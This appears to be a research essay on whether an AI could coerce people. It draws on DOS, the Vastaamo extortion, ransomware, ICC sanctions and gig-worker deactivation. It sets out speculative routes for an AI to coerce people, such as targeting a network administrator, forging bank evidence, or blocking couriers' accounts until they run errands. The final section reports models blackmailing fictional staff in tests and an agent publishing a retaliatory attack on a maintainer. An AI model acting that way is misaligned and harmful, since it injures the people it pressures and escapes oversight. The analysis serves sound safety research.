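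But the threat kept some of its power. When Nicole told Mack that she was leaving, she faced two hours of criticism and asked repeatedly about her collateral. She left believing that it was safe as long as she did not speak publicly. Others stayed silent out of shame, even after newspapers had reported the story. At the trial, Garaufis let victims testify without giving their full names, partly because fear of publicity might otherwise have kept them from testifying.

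### Whom DOS could reach

DOS obtained extreme obedience with little physical force, but only from a small, highly selected group. About 150 women joined, fewer than 1% of the roughly 17,000 people who had taken NXIVM's courses. Recruiters looked for women who were having difficulties, and each woman who joined trusted someone in the group enough to hand over the first piece of collateral. An AI that needed a particular network administrator could not choose its target this way.

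DOS also did not last long. Its first public defections came less than two years after its first vows, and its growth made it harder to keep secret, because every new recruit had a husband, a mother or a friend who might notice that something was wrong.

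## Mass extortion by criminals: the Vastaamo patients and ransomware

The women in DOS gave their secrets to people they trusted. Online extortionists are usually strangers to their targets and have no police or guards, so they are closer to an AI acting alone. Some threaten thousands of people at once, which makes it possible to estimate how many targets give in.

### The Vastaamo patients

In November 2018 a hacker copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The database held notes on about 33,000 people. In September 2020 he demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth €366,000, from the company in return for not publishing the notes. Vastaamo went to the police and did not pay. On 21 October he began posting the notes online, 100 patients at a time. Two days later he posted the whole database because of a mistake in his commands.

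On 24 October the hacker wrote to the patients themselves, demanding €200 or €500 in bitcoin from each. The district court's judgment, Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R23 3965* (2024), lists 20,745 attempted extortions of patients and 20 completed ones. So about 0.1% of the patients paid, and the hacker made at most €10,000. If everyone had paid €200, he would have made more than €4 million.

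The true share may be somewhat higher. Someone ashamed enough to pay might not tell the police, who were still tracing the patients' payments during the trial. WIRED UK's *A dying man, a therapist and the ransom raid* reports that other people tried to pay and failed, and they too had given in to the threat. But even if nine people had paid secretly for each one the court knew about, the share would still be just under 1%.

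### Why so few patients paid

The demand was small compared with the harm. Suppose a patient would pay €10,000 to keep her notes private. By the compliance rule, paying €200 makes sense if it lowers the chance of publication by more than two percentage points. Most patients therefore either thought paying would make almost no difference or had other reasons to refuse.

They had good reason to think paying would make no difference, because the hacker had put everyone's notes online the day before. According to the dates in the district court's judgment, this happened before the patients refused to pay, although The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* describes it as happening afterward. The hacker could still have done more damage. The full database was available for only an hour and 41 minutes, and neither the police nor a security company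 that tried to download it got all of it. The patients couldn't know this, and they had no reason to trust him anyway.

The breach was also national news by the time the emails arrived, so each patient knew that thousands of others had received one, whereas a woman in DOS might think she was alone. Many Finns sympathised with the patients, and some well-known patients said openly that they were among the victims. Vastaamo's website told patients not to pay and to keep the messages as evidence, according to Malwarebytes' *Vastaamo psychotherapy data breach sees the most vulnerable victims extorted* (2020). Paying also meant buying bitcoin at short notice, which most people had never done.

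Nobody can separate these causes, because no similar group of patients received the threat before the leak. A more careful extortionist would have approached people quietly, one at a time, before publishing anything. The Vastaamo extortionist had searched the notes for words connected with politicians, police officers and famous people, but his emails demanded the same sums from ordinary patients. A language model could have tailored each demand to the patient's notes.

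The 0.1% figure is therefore probably too low for a private, well-aimed threat, but it does show how much a threat's success depends on the circumstances. If each of the twenty network administrators in the earlier example had a 0.1% chance of giving in instead of 10%, the chance that at least one would provide access would fall from 88% to about 2%.

Refusing to pay did not protect victims from harm. Digital Watch's *Finnish data breach exposed thousands of patients* describes one patient's intense fear on learning that strangers could read her notes, and says victims lost trust in mental health services. Protos' *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients for bitcoin* mentions a suicide reportedly linked to the extortion. Victims can now receive €1,000 to €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their notes were, according to Piiroinen (2026), in *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten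 maksimi 2 000 euroon*. The minimum is five times the smaller ransom.

### How the police found the hacker

Only the police, who were on the victims' side, used physical force in this case. While the hacker was still bargaining with Vastaamo, they sent 0.1 bitcoin, worth about €900, to the address he had given. He converted it into Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transfers, and then back into bitcoin. The district court found that the money had very probably ended up in a bank account belonging to Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finn with an earlier conviction for computer crime. The Independent reported that French police arrested him in February 2023 near Paris, where he was living under a false identity.

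Kivimäki denied everything, but in April 2024 the district court convicted him on all counts and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. In February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal upheld all the convictions and added eight months to his sentence, according to the broadcaster MTV Uutiset. The appeal court had released him in September 2025 because he had already spent so long in custody. In July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal and police issued a wanted notice for him, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). His lawyer thought he was abroad.

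An AI could extort money without a bank account in its own name, but a demand for money always gives investigators something to trace. So does a demand for a password, because investigators can watch who uses it.

### Two kinds of threat to companies

Companies pay extortionists far more often than the Vastaamo patients did. Ransomware gangs can lock a company's files and sell it the key, or copy the files and demand money for not publishing them. Many gangs do both, and some have stopped locking files.

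The threat to publish is blackmail. Locking files is closer to livelihood control, because a hospital or factory may be unable to work until it gets them back. It also provides better assurance. A gang can unlock a few files to prove that its key works, and once the company has the key, the gang can't take it back. (The files may still take weeks to restore, and some keys work badly.)

A gang paid to keep stolen data secret can't prove that it has deleted every copy. In February 2024, hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American health system. Its owner paid a $22 million ransom, and a second group then demanded more money for the same data. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the data. A few months later, someone used that data to extort individual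 school districts. When British police seized the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted.

### How many companies pay

The most widely quoted payment rates come from Coveware, an American firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Its quarterly figures have fallen a lot since 2019. Sophos, a security software company, gets a much higher figure by surveying organisations that have been attacked.

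| Who received the threat | When | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Vastaamo patients | October 2020 | 0.1% |
| Coveware's cases, all types | First quarter of 2019 | 85% |
| Coveware's cases, all types | Third quarter of 2025 | 23% |
| Coveware's cases, threat to publish only | Third quarter of 2025 | 19% |
| Companies in Sophos's survey whose files were locked | 2025 | 49% |

Coveware and Sophos both earn money from the fear of ransomware, and neither has a random sample of victims. Coveware may never hear from companies that quickly restore their files from backups, or from those that pay at once to keep the attack quiet. It also usually advises its clients not to pay for a promise to delete data. Sophos counts only companies whose files the attackers locked, which leaves out victims under less pressure. The share of victims who pay is therefore uncertain, and these sources are consistent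 with a figure between a fifth and a half.

The fall in ransom payments is better supported. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2026 that victims paid about $820 million in ransoms during 2025, around 8% less than the year before, although gangs claimed to have attacked about 50% more victims.

*Ransomware Economics* (2023), an independent study by Tom Meurs and colleagues, examined what makes companies pay, using nearly 500 attacks known to the Dutch police or to a firm that helps victims recover. Companies with usable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. Companies were no more likely to pay if they were insured or if the attackers had also stolen data, but the ransoms they did pay were 2.8 times as large with insurance and 5.5 times as large with data theft.

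The result for backups fits the compliance rule, because a company that can restore its own files loses much less by refusing. The result for stolen data suggests that the threat of publication persuaded few companies that would otherwise have refused to pay. However, Meurs and colleagues could not assign attacks at random. Gangs may steal data mainly from rich companies, which would explain some of the larger payments.

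Some governments have tried to make refusal compulsory. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies from paying ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. Like Schelling's driverless vehicle, a hospital that legally can't pay should be a less attractive target, but only if gangs know about the ban and believe it will hold while patients are waiting for treatment.

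Ransomware is strong evidence that coercion can work without police. Most gangs operate from another country, and the police in the victim's country are looking for them. In a 2025 survey by the security company Semperis, 40% of organisations that had suffered attacks said the attackers had threatened to physically harm executives. But companies were already paying gangs that had only locked their files, and locking a hospital's systems is frightening enough without threats of violence.

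### Threats with nothing behind them

Sextortion is extortion that threatens to release sexual images or information. In its bulk form, the sender emails huge numbers of people and claims to have filmed them through their webcams, but usually has no footage. Some emails include an old password from a data leak to make the claim more convincing.

Masarah Paquet-Clouston and colleagues examined 4,340,736 of these messages in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019). They traced payments to the bitcoin addresses in the messages and estimated that the senders made at least $1.3 million in 11 months. One group probably controlled most of the money.

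If the average payment was $500, $1.3 million would mean 2,600 payments, or about one for every 1,700 messages. This estimate is very rough. The sample missed many messages from the same criminals, which would make the true rate lower, while payments the researchers could not trace would make it higher. One person can also receive several messages. Even so, an empty bluff may have worked almost as often as the threat to the Vastaamo patients, whose notes the hacker had. In both cases, the recipients had little reason to trust the sender, and having real compromising material does not change that.

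The FBI received nearly 55,000 complaints about sextortion in 2024, with reported losses of about $33 million. These figures combine bulk emails with cases in which the criminal had real images, so they can't show how often either kind works.

Between October 2021 and March 2023, two American agencies, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, received more than 13,000 reports of sextortion targeting at least 12,600 victims under 18, mostly boys. They linked at least 20 suicides to these crimes. *Sextortion*, a research review, also describes lasting fear, shame and self-blame among victims. Unlike the Vastaamo patients, these young people often didn't know that anyone else had been threatened in the same way. Police advise victims not to pay and to tell someone they trust.

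### What criminals have done with AI

AI has begun to do the parts of extortion that used to require skilled people. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped to decide which data to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and tailored a ransom note to each victim.

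The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking files. Some of his demands exceeded $500,000. It is unclear how many victims paid. Anthropic closed his accounts. He directed the attacks himself, whereas in the developers' tests models turned to blackmail without anyone telling them to.

The criminal who used AI against 17 organisations could fit each threat to its target, whereas Kivimäki searched patients' notes for a few keywords. This supports Stevens's argument that AI removes the limit on how many victims a blackmailer can manage, although 17 organisations is still far fewer than thousands.

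Other criminals have used AI for other parts of extortion. In July 2025 the security company EclecticIQ described a ransomware group that offered its members a chatbot to negotiate with victims, which would help members who spoke poor English. That December, the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs from social media to convince families that they had kidnapped a relative. In these fake kidnappings, AI makes a threat of physical force look real when the criminals are holding no one.

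Amazon reported a larger operation in February 2026. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical skill had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls, devices that protect office networks, in over 55 countries. The attackers went after backup systems, as ransomware gangs often do before locking files, but Amazon did not report any ransom demands. The attackers tended to give up on well-protected networks and try others.

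AI does not yet seem to have made victims more willing to pay, since the share of Coveware's cases that ended in payment was still falling in 2025. So far it has mainly let criminals make more attempts with less skill. More attempts can bring in more money even when a smaller share of victims pay. A gang that attacks 1,000 companies and gets 100 payments can earn more than one that attacks 100 and gets 23.

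### Wanting money once

An AI that needs one password could work much as these criminals do and ignore everyone who refused. A ruler can't ignore the people who refuse, because if only 23% of a population obeyed an order to stay at home, the streets would still be full. Criminals also demand something easy to give. A company can send bitcoin in a few minutes and then return to normal, whereas obeying a ruler may mean informing on a colleague or working for years at a job the person hates.

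A ransom payment also gives criminals little control over what the victim does next. A company that gets its files back can repair its network, make better backups and call the police. To keep the company obedient, the gang would have to stay inside its systems while engineers searched for it, or keep making demands based on the stolen data. Further demands followed the payments by Change Healthcare and PowerSchool, which gives other victims a reason not to pay the first demand.

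## Cut off from banks and work today: sanctioned judges and platform workers

A ransomware gang loses its hold on a company once engineers have cleaned the network. Banks and employers have a more lasting hold on people, who need wages and a way to pay their bills every month. Since 2025 the US government has used sanctions to exploit that dependence against judges in The Hague whom its police can't arrest. Ride-hailing and delivery companies also exploit it when their software dismisses drivers who have never met a manager. Neither method requires anyone to confront the person physically, so an AI without police might try something similar.

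### How a listing in Washington closes a bank account in Europe

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Its judges had also authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged crimes by American servicemen.

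The United States responded in February 2025, when Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14203*, accused the court of "illegitimate and baseless actions" against the United States and Israel and declared sanctions. Rubio (2025), in *Imposing Further Sanctions In Response To The ICC’s Ongoing Threat*, objected that court officials had pursued Americans or Israelis without either country's consent. The court's founding treaty covers crimes committed on a member's territory by people of any nationality. According to van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, the US wants the court's powers to apply only to nationals of member states.

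By the end of 2025 the US had listed eight judges and three prosecutors. Several layers of companies carry out a listing. Once the government publishes a person's name, Americans and American companies may no longer provide services to that person or accept services from them, and must freeze any of the person's property they hold. Wilful violations can bring criminal penalties under Treasury rules (Office of Foreign Assets Control, 2025), and the law behind those rules allows up to 20 years in prison.

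Visa, Mastercard, Apple and Amazon are American companies, so they cut off anyone under US sanctions, wherever that person lives. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, lost all her credit cards at once, along with her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts. *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*, an article on the website Justice Info, reports her account of this to members of the European Parliament.

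European companies then stop serving the person too. The day after Hohler's listing, a European bank where she had been a customer for decades told her it was closing her account. Other banks rejected her payments, even those in euros between European banks. She also said the sanctions had disrupted the education and job opportunities of sanctioned officials' relatives.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned in August 2025, describes similar problems. He booked a hotel in France through the American company Expedia, which cancelled the reservation within hours. Orders from European shops can fail if the American company UPS is due to deliver them. Guillou is 50 and remembers how to live without the internet. He told journalists that such sanctions would be "a true civil death" for a 25-year-old whose whole life is online (Corlin, *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s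 daily life into a nightmare*, 2026).

A European bank may close a sanctioned judge's euro account even though American law doesn't directly govern it. International banks need dollars, which they usually get through banks in New York, and they want to avoid a penalty like BNP Paribas's. In 2014 that French bank pleaded guilty to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. If a judge's account earns a bank €300 a year, and the bank sees one chance in 100,000 that keeping it will lead to a €100 million penalty, the expected penalty is €1,000. The bank does better to close the account, even if it could probably keep it legally. Guillou and others call this over-compliance.

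The arrangement resembles Basu's model of the landlord and the merchant, except that the US government doesn't hurt itself by carrying out the threat. The government collects money when it fines a bank, and its courts can make the bank pay.

### What the judges did

The sanctions have worked very well on companies and much less well on judges. In December 2025, Gocha Lordkipanidze of Georgia and Erdenebalsuren Damdin of Mongolia voted to reject an Israeli appeal in the Gaza case, even though the US had already sanctioned nine of their colleagues. The US then sanctioned them for that vote. In August 2026 it also sanctioned the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

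The judges had reasons besides courage to refuse. They still had their posts and salaries, so the harm was serious but they could live with it. A judge who changed his vote under pressure would break his oath and disgrace himself. He would also gain little by complying, because he could not withdraw a warrant alone and the US had sanctioned him for decisions he had already made.

It is harder to tell whether the sanctions have made the court more cautious, because outsiders can't see which cases its staff have decided not to pursue. Kai Ambos, a German professor of criminal law, thinks they have. He points out that the court has gone quiet about Netanyahu, and wonders whether Germany declined to nominate a judge to avoid a quarrel with Washington. But the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, went on leave in May 2025 during an investigation into alleged sexual misconduct, which he denies, and his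 absence may also have slowed the court's work.

American employees of the court reacted differently from the judges. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor, was investigating crimes in Darfur, a case unrelated to Israel or the United States. After the US sanctioned his boss, he risked prosecution at home if he kept doing his job. He sued, and the Treasury gave him a licence to continue. Other American lawyers at the court also applied for licences. The licences did not cover cases against Americans, Israelis or citizens of certain allied countries.

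So the people within reach of American courts stopped work and asked permission, while the listed judges, whom the US could only cut off from money and services, kept working. The comparison involves few people, and an American lawyer may obey American law for reasons other than fear. It still suggests that the possibility of prison deterred people more than the loss of money and services did.

### Protecting the court

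On 9 October 2026 the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The sanctions cut the court off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies. American businesses have six months to end their dealings with it (Quell 2026, *'Piece by piece'*). Eight American allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, objected in a joint statement.

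The court had begun preparing long before this. In 2025 it paid its staff several months' salary in advance and decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package backed by the German government. These steps deal with the court's payroll and documents, but they can't restore a sanctioned judge's access to credit cards.

The European Union has a stronger tool in its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. If the EU added the American order to the list, a bank that closed a judge's account because of it would break EU law. The Dutch foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option". *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, recommends using the statute but acknowledges that member states have seldom applied it and have interpreted it differently.

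The statute's record isn't encouraging. The EU extended it in August 2018 to protect trade with Iran, and the French oil company Total left Iran that month anyway. A bank caught between the two laws has to consider which government would punish it more severely, and so far that has been the United States. For the statute to work, banks would have to fear European fines about as much as American ones.

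Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to activate the statute before a temporary American licence for dealings with the court expires. When journalists asked about it on 4 December, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still gave no clear answer, according to the Turkish news report *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* (Anadolu Ajansı). He said diplomacy still had a chance and pointed to a recent Commission notice meant to help European companies continue serving the court. Guillou had complained in September that fear of American tariffs was holding Europe back, so the governments protecting the judges may be under economic pressure themselves.

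Three days after McGrath spoke, the court's member states unanimously agreed to form a contact group of up to 11 countries to negotiate. They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). But several diplomats had privately told Reuters that the court could clarify its jurisdiction over sitting heads of state from non-member countries. The sanctions take full effect on 7 April 2027. A partial concession before then would be evidence that this kind of pressure can make an institution yield even when the individuals who work there have not.

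### How an app dismisses a driver

The judges at least knew who had cut them off and why. Many people who drive or deliver for an app learn from a message on their phone that they have lost their work. The companies call this deactivation, and it means the worker can't log in to take jobs.

Drivers can lose access to work because of low ratings. Uber averages the last 500 ratings that passengers gave a driver and sets a minimum for each city. Suppose the minimum is 4.6 out of 5. A driver with 500 ratings, all five stars except for some one-star ratings, would need more than 50 one-star ratings to fall below it. A new driver with only 20 ratings would need three, which could all come in one night.

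Fraud flags can get workers cut off faster. Software looks for patterns such as many cancelled trips, an implausible location, or two accounts on the same phone. Some apps also ask workers for a selfie and compare it with a stored photo. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, lost access to the app in 2021 after the company told him his selfies didn't match. He sued for discrimination, with support from Britain's equality regulator, and had got his account back by the time Uber settled in 2024.

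In 2023 the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organisation, published *Fired by an App*, a survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California. About two-thirds said a company had deactivated them at some point, temporarily or permanently, and 30% of those said they had received no explanation. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty had been deactivated, and companies later cleared nearly half of them of wrongdoing.

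Neither survey used a random sample. The Californian figure is probably too high for drivers in general, because people who have lost their accounts are more likely to answer a drivers' organisation. But those who gave up and found other work may not have heard about either survey. The number of people the companies later cleared is stronger evidence, because it is based on the companies' own reviews and not on workers' opinions of their treatment. It also shows that appeals sometimes work, although workers lose income while they wait.

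Platforms reply that they have to act quickly. If a passenger reports an assault, the company can't leave the driver on the road for a month while it investigates, and people who rent out their accounts put customers at risk. Uber also says that its staff review serious decisions, a claim that came before a court in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters.

### The Amsterdam judgments

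Drivers from Britain and Portugal brought the cases with the help of a union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. Uber had accused some of them of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers relied on the EU's data protection law, which restricts when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect someone.

Uber argued that employees on a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the evidence. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that in several of the dismissals this review had been little more than symbolic. The employees had not spoken to the drivers, and Uber hadn't shown what they had assessed. The court ordered the company to explain how the automated decisions had been made. In a parallel case, it required Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to disclose how its software calculated a fraud score for each driver and made deductions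 from their pay.

Uber maintained that humans had made the decisions and noted that the case concerned only a few drivers. A lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties after it failed to give two of them adequate information. The judgments were an important victory, but the drivers had been dismissed between 2018 and 2020, and a driver with rent to pay can't wait three years for an explanation.

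### Requiring a human decision

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone, although software may still recommend it. The people overseeing the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply. If it finds that the decision violated her rights, it must correct the decision within two more weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate her. At least every two years, platforms must also assess with workers' representatives how their automated systems affect people. The directive forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict who might join a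 union.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, and several were still preparing legislation as the deadline approached. Spain already had a 2021 law that treats delivery riders as employees and gives their representatives information about the algorithms. If a government misses the deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but they still have the data protection rights that the Amsterdam drivers used.

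Regulators can enforce those rights too. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old delivery rider, died in a road accident in Florence while working for Glovo. The next day Glovo sent him an automatic message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms. Italy's data protection authority investigated Glovo's Italian subsidiary and fined it €5 million in November 2024.

A rule that a human must decide does little good if the human approves everything. A reviewer who has to clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The company can still report that a person made every decision, and a court would then have to work out whether that was true, as in Amsterdam. In the United States, most platform workers are independent contractors, and companies can usually drop them with little notice, but since January 2025 Seattle has required 14 days' notice in most cases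 and an investigation by a human.

### AI agents that hire people

Uber's software applies rules the company chose. In 2026 a few AI agents began to hire and direct people. These agents had more freedom than Uber's software but very little power.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and offer them money for physical errands. Many people signed up, but there was much less work available. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services and earned nothing. The few tasks he found were mostly publicity for AI companies, so the agents were acting for people with something to sell.

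In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Luna wrote job advertisements, interviewed applicants by telephone and chose two people to hire. But Andon Labs was their legal employer, guaranteed their pay and said that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

In both cases a person or a company supplied the money and could withdraw it. An agent that offers $50 for an errand has almost no leverage over the person it hires, who can turn down the next errand and be no worse off. The agent would gain leverage only if someone came to rely on it for most of their income. That could happen to many people if AI weakens workers' bargaining power in general, but these experiments are far from creating that kind of dependence.

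### What an AI would need

An AI could cut people off in the same way by taking over software that already decides who gets paid. But this software has authority only because people or institutions back its decisions. If an AI added a false name to one bank's sanctions list, that bank might freeze the customer's account within minutes. Other banks would be unaffected, and the customer could complain to a regulator or open another account. In the EU, banks must generally offer a basic account to any legal resident.

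A false entry in the Treasury's list would spread much further, because banks worldwide load the list into their systems. But the Treasury could publish a correction just as easily. The judges have stayed cut off because the government that listed them wants them cut off and defends the listing. Even so, courts can limit the government's use of sanctions. In the summer of 2025, within months of Trump's order, a federal court in New York permanently barred the government from applying the order to two American law professors who were advising the International Criminal Court's prosecutors.

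An AI would have a better chance if it exploited the banks' caution. It could send several banks forged evidence that someone was laundering money. Each might quietly close that person's account, and many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. Because of this secrecy, the AI would have to tell the victim that it was responsible. It would also have to convince him that it could undo the damage. A bank that has decided a customer is too risky won't necessarily take him back when the accusations stop, so he would have little assurance that obeying would help.

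Platforms make it easier to assure a victim that complying will end the punishment, since one change in a database restores a driver's account. They also make coercion harder to detect, because a company that wrongly deactivates many people every month is unlikely to notice 50 more. An AI inside its systems could block a courier, promise to unblock him if he collected a package from a certain address, and restore his account an hour after he did. This would work best on someone who gets all his income from one app. Many drivers use two or three, so losing one would harm them less.

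How long such an AI could continue would depend on how soon the company realised that something was wrong. An engineer who knew could restore the accounts in an afternoon and cut off the AI's access. But a company that trusts its software can take years to accept that it is wrong. In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that wrongly showed money missing from local branches. The Post Office believed the system over the people who ran the branches. More than 900 of them were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, and many others paid back money they had never taken. A judge found in 2019 that the software had serious faults, but Parliament did not quash the convictions until 2024.

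The Post Office could do this for so long because it had contracts, debt claims and criminal courts on its side. Nobody had hijacked Horizon, and it made no demands of its own. Unlike the branch managers, a courier who is told to collect a strange package has a message that the company obviously didn't intend to send. Whether he reports it depends partly on whether a person reads the reports. If his last five appeals brought only automatic replies, he may collect the package because that seems quicker.

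## AI systems that have threatened or pressured people

AI agents have already attacked or tried to manipulate real people. Those incidents and developers' tests provide some direct evidence on whether an AI could coerce anyone. To do so, the AI would have to be willing to make a threat and have leverage over its target, and the target would have to give in. Evidence about one of these conditions is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If a model sends a blackmail message to a fictional manager in a test, we still don't know how a real manager would respond. Criminals' use of AI for extortion doesn't settle whether a model would threaten people on its own, because the criminals had already decided to do it.

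### Why models blackmailed people in tests

In 2025 tests, models from several developers blackmailed fictional employees. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause in Anthropic's Claude 4 models and tests several ways of training the behaviour away.

Researchers considered whether such behaviour had been accidentally rewarded in Anthropic's training or was a side effect of training the models to be more capable. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user. The models had therefore learned little about how to behave when they could send emails or use other tools on their own.

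Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in this position falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes many science-fiction stories about badly behaved AIs, and treats the test as the beginning of another such story. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because the safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, not how other AIs do. But the model also misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude.

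A threat from an AI that is acting out a story can do as much harm as one from an AI with a plan. But acting out a story would be a poor basis for governing a population, because the AI would have to keep pursuing the same aim in thousands of situations that don't resemble the story.

The researchers then tried different kinds of training, with very different results.

| What they trained the model on | What they measured | Before | After |
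|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that included ethical reasoning | Average of three tests | 22% | about 3% |
| Documents about Claude's principles and stories about good AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

The 22% is an average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, so it is not a blackmail rate. The first kind of training did surprisingly little, even though the model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting almost exactly the temptations in the tests. Training made much more difference when the examples explained why the AI declined.

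Training on conversations in which a person asked the AI for advice about an ethical dilemma also improved the test results. The AI faced no temptation in these conversations, but they helped as much as a set of tempting situations 28 times as large. The stories in the third row weren't about blackmail either.

Kutasov and colleagues warn against training a model on situations that closely resemble those used to test it. In their experiments, this lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on broader checks, so a developer could miss a problem that remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after this kind of training, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, but the researchers do not treat this as a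 guarantee.

Even apart from the limited range of the tests, finding no blackmail in them doesn't show that a model will never blackmail anyone. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no blackmail, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the model would blackmail someone in about 30 of 10,000 comparable situations.

### When later training rewards misbehaviour

Developers often keep training a model after they have taught it good principles, and the later training can reward bad behaviour by mistake. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied the effects of this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm and being honest. Then they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

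Halfway through this second stage, the models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same rewards. By the end there was little difference, so learning the rules slowed the change but did not prevent it.

The models that had learned the rules gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers.

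Khursheed and colleagues also ran a version of the 2025 tests before they rewarded any bad behaviour. Teaching the model rules hadn't helped. Two of the three versions of the model took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third took them about as often. This is hard to square with the large improvements that Kutasov and colleagues found, but the model was smaller and the rules were different. (One of them told the model to prefer certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether training had worked.)

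No model in this study was rewarded for blackmail, so the results don't show how readily a model would learn it. But if a developer rewarded an agent for getting its code accepted, the agent might learn to pressure reviewers if that worked.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires any new contribution to involve a person who understands the code. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

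In his first account of the attack, which also appears in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes how the agent searched his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, and searched the internet for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented some invented details as facts. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that research can be used as a weapon. It later apologised, but the attack stayed online.

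The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator claimed to have sent the agent mostly replies of five to ten words, and not to have ordered the attack or read it before it went online. A file describing the agent's personality referred to it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole.

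In the last part of his series, Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives his own estimate of what happened:

- a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval
- a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it
- a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI

The best evidence that the agent acted alone is the timing. It was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. It also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. But nobody can verify the operator's account, and the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time. The percentages are the target's own judgement, but they seem reasonable on this evidence.

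This was retaliation rather than strict blackmail. The agent published its post after Shambaugh had refused its code, without first threatening to publish unless he accepted it, and it had no damaging secret to reveal. Shambaugh thinks it was trying to shame him into changing his mind, but the post was already public, and accepting the code would not have undone the damage. The attack could put more pressure on other maintainers, who might now expect the same treatment if they turn an agent down.

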